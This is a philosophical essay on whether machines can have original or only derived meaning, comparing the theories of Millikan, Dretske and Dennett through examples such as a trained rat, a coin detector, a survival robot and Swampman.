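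The premise needs to be stronger, however, because other people's thoughts also help to produce many human beliefs. A teacher may tell a pupil that Paris is the capital of France so that the pupil has a true belief to rely on later. The belief's purpose has then passed through the teacher's representation of it, but the belief isn't borrowed in the way a gauge reading is. The pupil's own belief-forming mechanisms would have given the belief its function even if the teacher had been talking absent-mindedly, but the first fuel gauge would have had no function without the engineer's plan. The premise should therefore be that a thing has its function *only* because someone else represented the purpose.

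This stronger premise still concerns only where the content came from. It would show that the content wasn't original, but it could still be intrinsic, like that of the robot that outlives everyone who knew of it. To show that all of a machine's content is borrowed, one would have to establish the premise for every function that content depends on.

### Objections to derived functions

Garson's main complaint is that derived functions are an ad hoc repair. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) argues that a thing can have a direct function without being a copy. Synapses in the brain compete, and some outlast their rivals because of what they do. Synapses don't reproduce, but Garson thinks that outlasting rivals in this way is enough to give them direct functions. In the 2019 book he complains that Millikan first denies direct functions to things that aren't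 copies and then gives them functions after all by introducing derived functions, which he describes as functions "of a lesser rank". He grants that her combination of direct and derived functions works.

Roloff replies that every selection theory has to accept relational functions, and that derived functions follow from them. The pigment mechanism's function is to match the chameleon's skin to its surroundings, not to produce one fixed colour. Saying that it is supposed to turn the skin brown on a brown branch only applies this relational function to a particular branch. Saying that the brown skin is supposed to hide the chameleon only adds the next effect that the mechanism was already supposed to have. Garson's own theory will have derived functions too, since some of the synapses that outlast their rivals will have relational functions. This answers the charge that Millikan added derived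 functions merely to rescue her theory, but it doesn't show that only copies can have direct functions, and Roloff doesn't claim that it does.

In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru objects that Millikan has two theories of function. A direct function comes from a long history of selection, while a derived function comes from the recent activity of some mechanism, and Capraru asks what makes them functions of the same kind. If derived functions followed from direct ones, it would be contradictory to say that a chameleon's brain has the function of camouflaging the animal and normally does so by producing matching patterns, but that the present pattern has no function. Capraru finds the combination implausible but not contradictory.

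One might answer that the match between skin and background has the function, since earlier matches of the same kind saved earlier chameleons. Capraru thinks this fails for something as simple as a pen, which doesn't match anything in particular when it leaves the factory, since a stranger may use it decades later on another continent.

Roloff replies that not all functions have to be relational. Pens and hammers are supposed to have the same effect every time, while cameras and blood pressure gauges are supposed to produce something that corresponds to something else. Every proper function, relational or not, depends on a history of selection, and a derived function depends on the same history as the direct function of the mechanism behind it.

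This explains what direct and derived functions have in common, but Capraru still seems right that someone could, without contradiction, accept everything Millikan says about the pigment mechanism and decline to call the resulting pattern functional. Millikan herself says that neither the skin colour nor the background has a proper function on its own, only the whole relational structure. But that person would be rejecting only a way of speaking, and no fact about chameleons would be in dispute. Facts about the mechanism would also still settle whether a bee's dance was wrong. It would be wrong if it didn't match the nectar's location, because the mechanism was supposed to produce a dance that did.

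Capraru's theory traces an artifact's function to its maker's intention. On this theory, intentions set a standard because our ancestors normally survived by fulfilling their intentions. This explanation is close to Millikan's step from an evolved mechanism to a particular intention, so it is not clear that Capraru's theory is much more unified than hers.

Roloff's defence makes another objection harder to answer. González de Prado Salas, in *Whose purposes?*, argues that the purposes evolution produces belong to lineages, not to individual organisms or their traits, so they can't satisfactorily explain intentionality. Derived functions offer a possible reply, since no lineage ever had the purpose of getting one particular kite out of a tree. But if derived functions only redescribe old relational functions, as Roloff says, it is less clear that they give the individual a purpose of its own.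 Millikan can reply that the mechanism, the desire and the circumstances that determine this function all belong to the woman. Whether that makes the purpose hers depends on what owning a purpose requires, which a theory of function doesn't settle.

A further objection is that intentions are purposeful in a different way from organs. Millikan has claimed that there is no interesting theoretical line between biological and intentional purposes. Smith (2020), in *Purposes, Parts, and Persons*, disagrees, drawing on biologists' distinction between proximate and ultimate explanations. Biologists can explain birdsong proximately, by hormones and the length of the day, or ultimately, by how singing helped the birds' ancestors to reproduce. Smith argues that a person's intentions are proximately purposeful, while the neural mechanisms behind them are ultimately purposeful, and that the purposes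 of intentions therefore don't reduce to those of the mechanisms.

Millikan can agree that intentions differ from organs, since she holds that intentional purposes work through inner representations and the heart's purpose doesn't. She thinks people resist the idea that their purposes depend on evolutionary history because they assume that what they intend is simply given to them in consciousness, and nobody is conscious of their evolutionary history. She answers by citing the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, who hold that what a person means by a word can depend on the person's relations to the world. Those relations aren't simply given in consciousness either, so she sees no reason to exclude relations to the past.

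This reply removes one reason for doubting that intentions get their purposes from history, but it doesn't prove that they do. Smith accepts that intentions may well have proper functions, and denies only that these functions are the whole reason intentions are purposeful. If Smith is right, the woman's intention can still pass a function on to the pole, but derived functions don't fully explain what it is for her to have a purpose.

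## Dretske on instruments, minds and the source of their functions

The American philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with Millikan that nothing represents without a function, but he meant a narrower kind of function. Millikan works out what a sign means from what its consumers need in order to succeed. Dretske thought that a representation has an indicator function, the job of carrying information about some condition, and that its content is the information it is supposed to carry. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he compares animals with gauges, doorbells and thermostats. He argues that people give instruments assigned functions, while evolution and learning give animals natural functions, which don't depend on anyone's purposes.

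### Indication

Dretske calls carrying information "indicating". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an event of type R indicates a condition C if and only if the probability of C given R is one. The definition assumes that certain background conditions hold. For a fuel gauge, these include an intact wire and a float that moves freely.

C doesn't have to cause R for R to indicate C. A falling barometer can indicate a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. The link doesn't have to be a law of nature either. In Dretske's neighbourhood a ringing doorbell indicates a visitor, because only visitors press the buttons. If people started making the buttons out of nuts and squirrels rang the bells, the same sound would no longer indicate a visitor.

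As with the jammed fuel gauge, indication alone cannot be wrong. When a squirrel presses a doorbell, the ring indicates only that something has pressed the button. But if the doorbell's job is to indicate visitors, it has failed.

Dretske nevertheless regarded indication as a simple form of original intentionality. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's course notes *Dretske's Compass* reconstruct his argument. A compass indicates magnetic north. Polar bears may live in the same direction, but the compass doesn't indicate the habitat of polar bears, since moving the bears to a zoo would not move the needle. What a compass indicates therefore depends on how one describes the place, and the same is true of what a person believes. Dretske takes this dependence as a sign of intentionality and concludes that the compass has intentionality that nobody gave it.

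By this test, smoke and tree rings also have original intentionality, which may seem a reason to reject the test. But the compass example also shows that an instrument depends on people only for the standard by which it can be wrong. The needle's link with magnetic north is a physical fact that doesn't depend on interpretation.

### Three types of representational system

*Explaining Behavior* sorts representational systems into three types, which Scaruffi summarises in *The Nature of Consciousness*. The elements of a Type I system, such as the symbols on a map or in a code, cannot indicate anything on their own. Suppose someone at dinner uses a salt cellar to represent the lorry in a road accident. The salt cellar's position doesn't depend on where the lorry was. It stands for the lorry because the speaker says so, and if it is in the wrong place, the mistake is the speaker's. The Stanford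 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the percent sign and the red octagon of a stop sign as examples whose meaning rests on a collective arrangement of this kind.

Type II consists of instruments such as the fuel gauge. Their states do indicate things, but people decide which of those things it is the instrument's job to indicate. In a thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools, and the designer gives it the job of indicating the temperature.

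In a Type III system, the states indicate something and have the function of indicating it, a function that no one assigned. Dretske's examples come from animal nervous systems. Part of an animal's visual system, for instance, goes into different states depending on the orientation of the lines in view, and evolution has given it the function of doing this.

An assigned function determines which condition a gauge represents, and therefore when its readings are false. Suppose a fuel gauge's float is jammed halfway up an empty tank, so the needle points to the halfway mark. A driver using the gauge to measure fuel gets a false reading, but a mechanic using it to measure the current in its wire gets a true one, even though nothing inside the gauge differs between the two uses.

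However, no assignment can add the link with the world. A toymaker can paint a needle at the halfway mark and say that it shows a toy car's fuel level, but the needle carries no information about any tank and has meaning only in the way that the salt cellar does.

An assigned function also can't explain how meaning arises in the first place. In an essay that Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III* quotes at length, Dretske compares a theory of thought to a recipe. He argues that a recipe for thought can't list interpretations among its ingredients, including other people's, just as a recipe for candy can't list candy.

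Dretske had already applied this idea to computers in *Machines and the Mental* (1985). People can change what a computer's symbols mean without changing what the computer does with them. A spreadsheet adds a column in the same way whether the figures stand for pounds or sheep. Dretske argued that symbols whose meaning comes wholly from their users mean nothing to the machine. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he similarly held that symbols are information only if they are relevant to whatever manipulates them.

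Dretske agreed with Searle up to this point, but he treated Searle's conclusion as an engineering problem. He looked for something that could be added to symbol manipulation so that a state's meaning would help to explain what the system does.

### How learning gives a state its job

Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. In an example that Richardson (1996) retells in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, a terrorist wires a bomb to the ignition of a general's car, and the car explodes when the general turns the key. Turning the key is the triggering cause, which explains why the explosion happened when it did. The terrorist's wiring is the structuring cause, which explains why turning the key set off a bomb instead of starting the engine.

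Ludwig (1993) explains in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that the same distinction applies to a thermostat. A fall in temperature below 68 degrees Fahrenheit triggers the heating. The structuring cause is the work of whoever connected the thermostat to the heater rather than the washing machine.

For Dretske, behaviour is a process in which an internal state C causes a movement M. A structuring cause explains why C causes M rather than some other movement or none. Dretske thought that beliefs explain behaviour through structuring causes, and he used learning to show how.

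Stich illustrates the theory with a rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a bar and a light. Pressing the bar delivers food, but only when the light is on. The rat has some internal state C that occurs when the light is on, and before training C has no effect on whether the rat presses the bar. The training might begin like this:

1. The light is off. The rat bumps against the bar and gets nothing.
2. The light is on, so C occurs. The rat happens to press the bar and gets food. The connection between C and pressing becomes slightly stronger.
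3. The light is off again. The rat presses and gets nothing, so its tendency to press when C is absent weakens.
4. The light is on, and C occurs. The rat presses sooner than before and gets food, and the connection becomes stronger again.

After many such trials, the rat presses the bar whenever it is hungry and C occurs. In Dretske's term, learning has recruited C as a cause of pressing because C indicated that the light was on. If C had occurred at random, pressing in response to it would have brought food no more often than pressing at other times, and no connection would have formed. Since C became a cause of pressing because of what it indicated, it now has the function of indicating that the light is on.

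C can now misrepresent. If an experimenter stimulates the rat's optic nerve in the dark, C may occur and the rat may press the bar. C has then failed to do what learning recruited it to do, and represents the light as on when it is off.

The triggering cause of a press is the occurrence of C, and the structuring cause is the earlier fact that C indicated the light. What C indicates therefore helps to explain what the rat does, an explanatory role that was missing in the spreadsheet example.

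With the thermostat, too, an engineer connected the metal strip to the heater because the strip indicates temperature, but the indication has its effect through the engineer's beliefs. An engineer who wrongly believed that some other strip bent in the cold would have installed that one just as readily. By contrast, the experimenter's beliefs about C make no difference to the rat, and the experimenter need not know that C exists.

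This works only if the rat wants food. Dretske identifies that desire with the rat's tendency to form such connections when a movement results in food. The rat doesn't get this tendency from the experimenter.

### Functions from evolution and functions from learning

In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske separated two distinctions that are often confused when instruments are compared with animals. A function is conventional if it comes from people's purposes, and natural if it doesn't. A state's function is systemic if it comes from what the whole system is for, and acquired if that particular state gained it later. A speedometer shows that the two distinctions are independent. Its mechanism responds to the axle's speed, but the car's speed also depends on the size of the tyres, so the manufacturer has to decide which number to print at each needle position.

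| | Systemic | Acquired |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | The speedometer's mechanism has the job of showing how fast the axle turns, because engineers built it for that | One position of the needle has the job of showing 60 miles an hour, because the manufacturer printed "60" there to suit the tyres |
| Natural | Part of the visual system has the job of indicating the orientation of lines, because of evolution | The rat's state C has the job of indicating the light, because of learning |

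Dretske used the distinction to separate sensory experience, whose content is systemic, from thought, whose content is acquired. Acquired content can also be assigned, as it is for the speedometer's "60".

Dretske thought that evolved and learned functions differ in how well they explain behaviour. His 1999 paper on machines, plants and animals, which Butlin (2022) discusses in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses the example of the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. The plant must have some internal state that correlates with the season and causes the change. But Dretske thought that this state, like the strip in a thermostat, is not a thought that governs behaviour. A bird that has learned to peck at red pellets does have such a thought, because its own experience connected the state that indicates red pellets with pecking.

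His reason is that natural selection explains facts about populations. If a choir admits only good singers, its admissions policy explains why all its members sing well, but not why any one of them can sing. Similarly, Dretske argues, selection explains why there are now many plants whose inner state causes the colour change, but not why it does so in this plant. That explanation has to come from the plant's genes and growth.

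Laurier (1995), in *Fonction d'indication et sélection naturelle*, argues that evolved and learned indicator functions have the same explanatory value. Choirs and plants differ in a way that supports this conclusion, since a choir's policy doesn't teach anyone to sing, but each generation of plants passes its wiring on to the next. If the state had not coincided with midsummer in this plant's ancestors, the ancestors with that wiring might have left no descendants, and this plant would then not have inherited it. Dretske can reply that this is a fact about how the plant came to exist, and that the plant itself never responded to any link between the state and the season. But this reply shows only that the rat and the plant have different histories, not that only one of those histories explains behaviour.

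Butlin reports a broader doubt raised by Dennett, who questioned why learning, rather than evolution or design, should have to connect a state with behaviour. One answer is that without this requirement, plants and thermostats would count as agents. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying and suggests that agents may also need some independence from the information that went into their original design. This would explain why learning matters, and it would apply to both animals and machines.

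If Laurier is right, Dretske loses his reason for ranking the rat above the plant. The thermostat still differs from both, because the strip gets its function from people's purposes.

### Does correlation combine with function?

Dretske's theory combines reliable correlation with biological function. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that the two don't fit together as Dretske needs, because evolution and learning select for success, and a state can be useful without being reliable. He also argues that this mismatch points towards a better theory.

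Suppose a rabbit runs for cover whenever a certain inner state occurs, and a hawk is present on only one in 20 of those occasions. Running uses one unit of energy. If the rabbit stays put when there is a hawk, it loses the equivalent of 100 units. Ignoring the state would therefore lose it an average of 5 units each time (one-twentieth of 100), compared with 1 unit for running. Selection therefore favours the connection between the state and running, although the state is usually a false alarm and never comes close to indicating a hawk in Dretske's sense.

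The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out a related difficulty, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Learning can recruit a state to indicate a condition only if the state already indicates it. On Dretske's definition, a state indicates a condition only if the condition has a probability of one given the state, so during learning the state can never occur without the condition. Few states in real animals are likely to be that reliable during learning and prone to error afterwards.

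Dretske could relax the definition, so that a state indicates whatever it makes more probable. He sometimes wrote as if indication came in degrees, but in 1981 he had argued against loosening it. Under the looser definition, the rabbit's state would indicate many things, such as shadows and passing pigeons, and it would raise the probability of some of them more than that of a hawk. To explain why the state means "hawk", Dretske would have to say that running helped when there was a hawk. That explanation relies on what benefits the user of the state, as Millikan's and Papineau's theories do.

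Millikan doubts that anything could have the function of producing a correlation. A correlation between red things and a certain type of visual state would have to hold across all human beings, but one person's visual system can't have the function of making other people's visual systems respond correctly. She compares the correlation to the sound of a heartbeat, which regularly accompanies the heart's success, though nothing has the function of producing it. This objection applies more to Dretske's wording than to his examples, since he could say that the rat's state has the function of occurring when the light is on in that rat's box.

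### What exactly does the state indicate?

The rat raises the same problem as Stich's dog with the drunken owner, but in a controlled experiment. In Stich's version of the Skinner box, the experimenter closes switch A, which turns on the light and closes switch B, which connects the bar to the food dispenser. C therefore indicates that the light is on, that switch A is closed, that switch B is closed, and that pressing the bar will produce food.

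The choice matters when the light comes on but the dispenser is disconnected. If C means that the light is on, the rat represents its situation correctly and is merely unlucky, but if C means that pressing will bring food, the rat has made a mistake. The rat's training can't determine which of these C means, because the light and the food always went together.

Stich also argues that what a state indicates is sometimes indeterminate, even before functions are considered. Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul, and so they also avoid viceroys, which look like monarchs. Suppose viceroys are common at one end of a region, become rarer towards the middle and are absent at the other end. Where there are no viceroys, a bird's inner state indicates monarchs. Where viceroys are common, it indicates "monarch or viceroy". What it indicates must change somewhere in between, but there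 is no principled way to say where. When a bird in the middle avoids one of the rare viceroys, it is therefore unclear whether the bird has made a mistake.

Dretske had considered a similar puzzle in 1986. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen water they need to survive. Someone who holds a bar magnet near the surface can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The magnets have failed if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field.

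Dretske's answer relied on learning. An animal that can learn new signs of the same danger has no fixed list of signs that its inner state could represent. It may react to a smell and a sound this week, and to a colour as well next week. The list changes while the danger stays the same, so the state represents the danger. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so every animal has a complete list. The answer also seemed to rule out misrepresentation by innate senses, and by 1988 Dretske no longer required learning for content in general, only for content that explains behaviour.

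Even if this answer works, it helps only with choosing between a distant condition and its nearer signs. It doesn't settle whether the rat's state means "light" or "food if I press", since neither is simply a nearer sign of the other. Richardson thinks that a fuller analysis of functions solves Stich's puzzle, and Stich complains that Dretske offers no analysis of function. The puzzle barely arises for instruments, so a function that depends on nobody's purposes may be harder to specify than one that people assign.

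### Baker's charge of circularity

Lynne Rudder Baker argues that Dretske's explanation of behaviour is circular. As Richardson presents the argument, Dretske has to accept two claims:

- A state has its meaning because learning has recruited it to cause a movement.
- Learning recruits the state because of its meaning.

If the rat's state C had no meaning until learning recruited it, its meaning can't have caused the recruitment. Dretske says that C acquires its meaning at the same time as it is recruited, but a property that C gets by being recruited still can't be the reason for recruiting it.

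Ludwig reaches a similar conclusion. C is connected to pressing because C used to indicate the light. The function of indicating the light results from that history and explains nothing further. A defender could say that when we mention C's content, we point indirectly to the earlier indication, which is the real cause. Ludwig answers that it would then be mysterious why anyone mentions content instead of the earlier facts.

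Richardson accepts Baker's objection but thinks a small change to the theory can meet it. Suppose the brain keeps any state that carries information, because information is useful in general. Such a state has a function before it affects any movement, which is to be available when the animal needs it. Learning can then recruit it partly because of what it means. As support, Richardson cites evidence that newborn babies have far more synapses than they will keep, and that those along frequently used paths survive while unused ones disappear. But a synapse might survive merely because it is active, whatever its activity correlates with. The evidence would support Richardson only if the brain keeps synapses because of the information they carry.

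Ludwig has a further objection, which Richardson's change doesn't meet. Learning connects the rat's state with one kind of movement, but a human belief isn't tied to any one kind. Someone who believes that you have insulted them may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. So a history in which the belief came to cause one kind of movement would not explain most of what it causes.

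These objections weaken Dretske's claim that content explains behaviour more than they weaken his account of where functions come from. Even if C's content is only a by-product of recruitment, it still wasn't assigned by anyone.

### An artifact that learns

The instruments in Dretske's examples don't learn, but many machines now do. Butlin reduces Dretske's theory of action to three conditions. A system's internal states must correlate with some feature of its surroundings, the system must learn to produce a certain output when in those states, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. Butlin argues that AlexNet, a neural network that its designers trained to sort images into 1,000 categories, meets all three. Some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connects that pattern to the answer "panda" because of this correlation.

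Butlin thinks this counts against Dretske's theory of agency, because AlexNet pursues no goal. Its states could still have content of their own, since a state can represent something without belonging to an agent.

According to Butlin, Dretske (1993) denies in *Can intelligence be artificial?* that a machine could be genuinely intelligent, on the grounds that genuine intelligence has to be learned and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in artificial networks. The argument is strong against a machine whose maker installs all its connections, but weak against one that forms some of them after it leaves the factory, unless "artificial" already means "not learned".

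McNamara's *Comments on "Can intelligence be artificial?"* (1993) offers engineers a way to avoid the problem. A system may acquire a new state that represents something, or a state it already has may come to represent something. An engineer could therefore build a machine whose internal states represent nothing at first but are "destined" to acquire particular contents once the machine starts interacting with its surroundings. The engineer could predict those contents without having assigned them.

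Suppose engineers build a warehouse robot and program it to strengthen whatever connections lead to fewer collisions. They expect it to rely on its camera. Instead, it learns to stop whenever a state connected to its microphone occurs, because that state goes with the hum of an approaching forklift truck. None of the engineers has thought about the hum. By the three conditions, learning has recruited the state because of what it indicates, just as it recruited the rat's, so the state's function is acquired. But a speedometer's "60" also has an acquired function, and people gave it that function, so this doesn't settle whether the function of the robot's state is conventional or natural.

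A function acquired through learning isn't conventional, or assigned, merely because someone set up the learning. The experimenter chose the rat's light, bar and food, and wanted the rat to press the bar when the light was on, but Dretske still counts the rat's state as having a natural function. Similarly, a pupil's belief isn't borrowed from a teacher merely because the teacher wanted the pupil to form it.

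The robot's standard of success has a different source from the rat's. Food was rewarding to the rat before the experimenter arrived, whereas collisions count as failures for the robot only because the engineers decided they should. One could therefore argue that the microphone state's function is conventional, since the engineers assigned the general task of avoiding collisions and the robot only learned what that task required in that warehouse. In Millikan's terms, the state would have a function derived from an assigned one. One could reply that the function is natural, since the engineers never gave the state the job of indicating forklifts, and it has this job because of a correlation they knew nothing about.

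Dretske's criteria don't settle this disagreement, because he wrote them for cases in which people supplied both the standard of success and the connection, as with the thermostat, or neither, as with the rat.

Stich's puzzle makes the disagreement harder to avoid. The microphone state correlated with the hum, with forklifts and with the danger of a collision. If someone plays a recording of a forklift and the robot stops, the state is in error if it means "forklift" but not if it means "hum". Choosing "forklift" or "danger of collision" because the engineers wanted the robot to avoid collisions and had no interest in sounds uses their purposes to decide what the state means. To that extent, the state's content is borrowed from them.

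## Dennett's reply that human meaning is derived too

Daniel Dennett agreed that a machine's states mean what they do because of the purposes of its makers and users. But he thought that much the same was true of people, with natural selection in place of the engineers. If so, we can't conclude from a machine's origins that it lacks the kind of meaning we have. He made this argument in a 1987 essay, *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, and expanded it in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). The argument relies on two examples, a coin detector and a robot.

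### The coin detector

An American drinks machine contains a device built to accept US quarters and reject other objects. When the device accepts a coin, it goes into a physical state, Q, which roughly means "this is a genuine US quarter". Some worthless slugs also put the device into Q. These cases are mistakes only because the people who designed, own and use the device want it to detect quarters. The physics alone doesn't make them mistakes, since the slugs cause Q as reliably as quarters do.

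Now someone moves the device to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is legal tender. Dennett reports that standard vending machines can't distinguish quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The device works as it did before, but accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake.

At what point did Q stop meaning "quarter"? Examining the device won't help, because it could be physically identical to one that the Panamanian government had ordered specially. Dennett imagines that it has a counter, which reads 1,435,792 after ten years in the United States and goes up by one with the first balboa. Resetting the counter to zero would make no difference either. What matters is why the device is doing this job:

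- If the new owners chose it because it could detect balboas, then it is right the first time it accepts one.
- If it reached Panama by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing. People may then start relying on it to tell balboas from the local slugs, and it gradually becomes a balboa detector, perhaps without anyone deciding that it should.

In the second case, the meaning does not change at an exact moment. Dennett holds that when the evidence supports more than one interpretation of a thing's function, no further fact makes one of them correct.

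Dennett thinks natural selection can fill the same role as the new owners. A frog has a visual state that makes it snap at small, dark, moving things, which in the wild are mostly flies. Suppose zookeepers raise frogs in a place without flies and launch food pellets past them. If the frogs that detect pellets best leave the most descendants, the state will eventually have the function of detecting pellets, though again at no exact moment. Papineau finds less indeterminacy in such cases than Dennett does. He argues that the wild frog's state represents flying insects, because catching insects is the specific function of the system that uses it. Both, however, base their answers on the history of selection.

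Dennett applies the same reasoning to human thought. He imagines a tribe whose word "glug" refers to an explosive gas in their marshes, which so far has always been methane. A visitor then shows them acetylene, and they call it glug. They know no chemistry, and nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions settles whether "glug" meant methane or any gas of that family, so nothing there settles whether they are mistaken. Dennett concludes that no hidden fact about their minds settles it either.

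This makes human meaning less precise than many people suppose, but it doesn't show that the meaning is derived, since a word can have vague boundaries without getting its meaning from somebody else. Dennett needs the robot example to show that human meaning is derived.

### The survival robot

Suppose a traveller wants to wake up in the year 2401 and must stay frozen in a capsule until then. The capsule needs power and protection, and the traveller can't count on distant descendants to provide them. A fixed building couldn't be moved out of the way if someone decided to run a motorway through it, so the traveller puts the capsule inside a giant mobile robot.

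The robot has to find energy and avoid danger. Other sleepers' robots compete for the same resources, so it must also judge when to cooperate and which robots to trust. Since the traveller can't foresee all this, the robot has to work out its own plans from the ultimate goal of keeping the traveller alive until 2401. It may start century-long projects that the traveller never imagined. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission for another cause.

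Someone who thinks that artifacts have only borrowed meaning must say that the robot's states still mean nothing except by courtesy of the traveller. Dennett calls this view "client centrism" and argues against it as follows:

1. Suppose that a thing made to serve someone's interests has only the meaning it borrows from them.
2. The traveller made the robot to stay alive, so all the robot's meaning is borrowed, however far its plans have drifted.
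3. Human beings are also survival machines, products of a design process that favoured whatever helped genes to replicate.
4. So human beings have only the meaning they borrow from their genes.

Anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable has to give up the first step. But then they can't deny that the robot has real meaning just because it was made to serve the traveller. Dennett recommends this option. He says our genes are the original source of our meaning, but experience and culture have let us go far beyond them, and a sufficiently sophisticated robot could go beyond its maker in the same way. The argument is meant to remove one reason for saying that no robot could have content of its own, not to prove that any particular robot does.

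In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett was surprised that philosophers had dismissed the claim about genes, since the biology behind it was uncontroversial. But the biology supports only the third step. The fourth also requires that genes can confer meaning, as the traveller can.

### Does natural selection have any meaning to lend?

The traveller has thoughts about fuel, danger and the year 2401, and the robot's states could inherit their meaning from these thoughts. But genes are molecules and don't think about anything. Natural selection doesn't represent anything either, because it is just some variants leaving more copies than others, with no plan of the result. So neither genes nor natural selection has any meaning that we could inherit.

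Dennett's own description of evolution supports this reply. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), he discusses the newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of its foster parents' nest. This leaves the cuckoo with fewer rivals for food, which is a good reason for the behavior, but Dennett calls the reason "free-floating" because it is "nowhere represented in the fledgling, or anywhere else".

Dennett can answer that representing things in advance isn't necessary. In a passage Nanay (2006) quotes in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, he calls the intentionality of natural selection "just as real" as ours and says it is harder to notice only because evolution is so slow and vast. He thinks we are entitled to attribute purposes to a system when doing so reveals patterns we would otherwise miss. Biologists find such patterns when they ask why giraffes have long necks.

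Searle would say that natural selection has only as-if intentionality, like the thirst of a lawn. But one can reject Dennett's answer without sharing Searle's views about consciousness. For Millikan, Dretske and Papineau, a thing represents only if it has states with the right sort of function, and natural selection has no such states. This objection to Dennett therefore succeeds unless one thinks, as he does, that having purposes is just a matter of being usefully described as having them.

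In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett also compares a written shopping list with a memorised one. He argues that the memorised list's meaning is just as derived, because both lists get their meaning from the shopper's plans. This may be true, but the plans are the shopper's own. The example shows that some of a person's thoughts get their meaning from their other thoughts, not that all of them get it from outside the person.

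Nanay looks for the difference between evolution and design elsewhere. If someone designed a corkscrew to open bottles, that is enough to explain why opening bottles is its function. But natural selection acted on my ancestors' hearts, so it explains the function of my heart only if mine is the same kind of organ as theirs. Nanay considers three ways to define the kind:

- Defining hearts by their function is circular, since the function is what we want to explain.
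- Shape won't do, because fish and mammals have differently built hearts, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
- Shared descent puts too much together, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg descend from the same limb.

One could restrict the third definition to recent ancestors, but Nanay objects that how far back "recent" reaches depends on what the trait has been selected for, and therefore on its function. A defender of evolved functions can reply that this isn't circular, since we can say that wings spread because they helped birds to fly without assuming that flying is their function. If Nanay's objection succeeded, it would also threaten Millikan's theory, which relies on the same sort of history.

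Nanay thinks Dennett needn't worry that a programmer has a plan and natural selection doesn't, provided both explain functions in the same way. But the plan matters to whether meaning is original.

### What the reply proves

If natural selection represents nothing, then the first living things with aboutness did not get it from anything that already had it, so theirs was original. Meaning still had a beginning even if, as Dennett thinks, it arose by small steps with no sharp line between having it and lacking it. Evolution therefore gives no reason to think that human meaning is derived. The robot's ultimate goal, however, did come from the traveller's thoughts, so the robot and its owner differ in a way that Dennett overlooks.

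This difference concerns only where their meaning came from. The robot's states could still have intrinsic meaning, since they can go on steering it away from cliffs while the traveller sleeps, even if nobody else is left to interpret them. Natural selection's lack of thoughts is no reason to deny this, though Searle would deny it because of his separate thesis about consciousness.

The coin detector is a weaker candidate for intrinsic content than the robot. Its state came to mean something new when people in Panama began to use it for a new purpose, though nothing inside it had changed. The robot uses its own states to find its way around, so those states don't need an outside user.

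It is also unclear whether everything the robot represents is borrowed in origin. The traveller wanted to survive, but the robot worked out for itself that an alliance with a particular neighbour would help. Dennett discusses a simpler robot that goes shopping with a note reminding it to buy a half gallon of milk only if that costs less than two quarts. If engineers installed this rule, the note's meaning derives from them. If they built the robot to be careful with money and it learned the rule from experience, it has a better claim to be the "author" of the note's meaning. On this view, a machine's meaning can be its own to a greater or lesser degree.

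### Is being designed the obstacle?

Three cases help to separate being designed from other things that might deprive a mind of content:

- Engineers scan a sleeping woman and build an exact duplicate of her from new materials.
- Lightning strikes a swamp and, by an extraordinary coincidence, the molecules there form an exact replica of a human being. The philosopher Donald Davidson introduced this case in 1987, and the replica is known as Swampman.
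- A couple decide before their daughter's birth that she will be a heart surgeon. They choose her books, schools and friends, and she grows up with the beliefs and ambitions they intended.

The table shows whether each person has thoughts with content of their own. Some answers are inferences from the philosophers' theories rather than verdicts they gave on these cases.

| | Engineered duplicate | Swampman | Planned daughter |
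|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dretske | Not at first, but learning can supply it | Not at first, but learning can supply it | Yes |
| Millikan | Yes | No, at least at first | Yes |
| Papineau | Yes, once the duplicate has learned; unclear before that | Not on his first reply; on his second, a real Swampman would refute his theory | Yes |

It makes no difference to Searle that engineers built the duplicate's brain, because he cares about what a brain can do now, and all three people have ordinary human brains.

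Dretske told Dennett that we could in principle create an artifact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it "at the moment of creation". The duplicate would therefore wake up without thoughts of her own and acquire them by learning. Dretske's theory implies the same about Swampman, so the duplicate initially lacks thoughts because she has no history of learning, not because she was engineered. Swampman may also have a more lasting difficulty, because by 1995 Dretske traced the content of sensory experience to evolution, and no amount of learning would give Swampman evolved senses.

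Dennett objects that it is odd to ignore the duplicate's past when engineers have built the results of that past into her brain. He thinks the ability to cope flexibly with new situations matters more than any particular history. This is hard to reconcile with his treatment of the coin detector, where only history distinguishes a detector of balboas from a detector of quarters. Perhaps he means that flexibility shows whether a system has real content, while history helps determine what that content is.

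Millikan requires a function to have a history, but engineers can pass that history on by copying. The duplicate's heart has the function of pumping because it is a copy of a heart that pumped blood, and the engineers would hardly have copied it if hearts did nothing useful. The mechanisms that form her beliefs have their functions for the same reason, even if the engineers don't know how those mechanisms work. Any new beliefs she forms then have derived functions, as everyone's do. Her old memories are a harder case, since the engineers copied the useless ones along with the useful ones. Swampman isn't a copy of anybody, so neither his heart nor his belief-forming mechanisms have functions.

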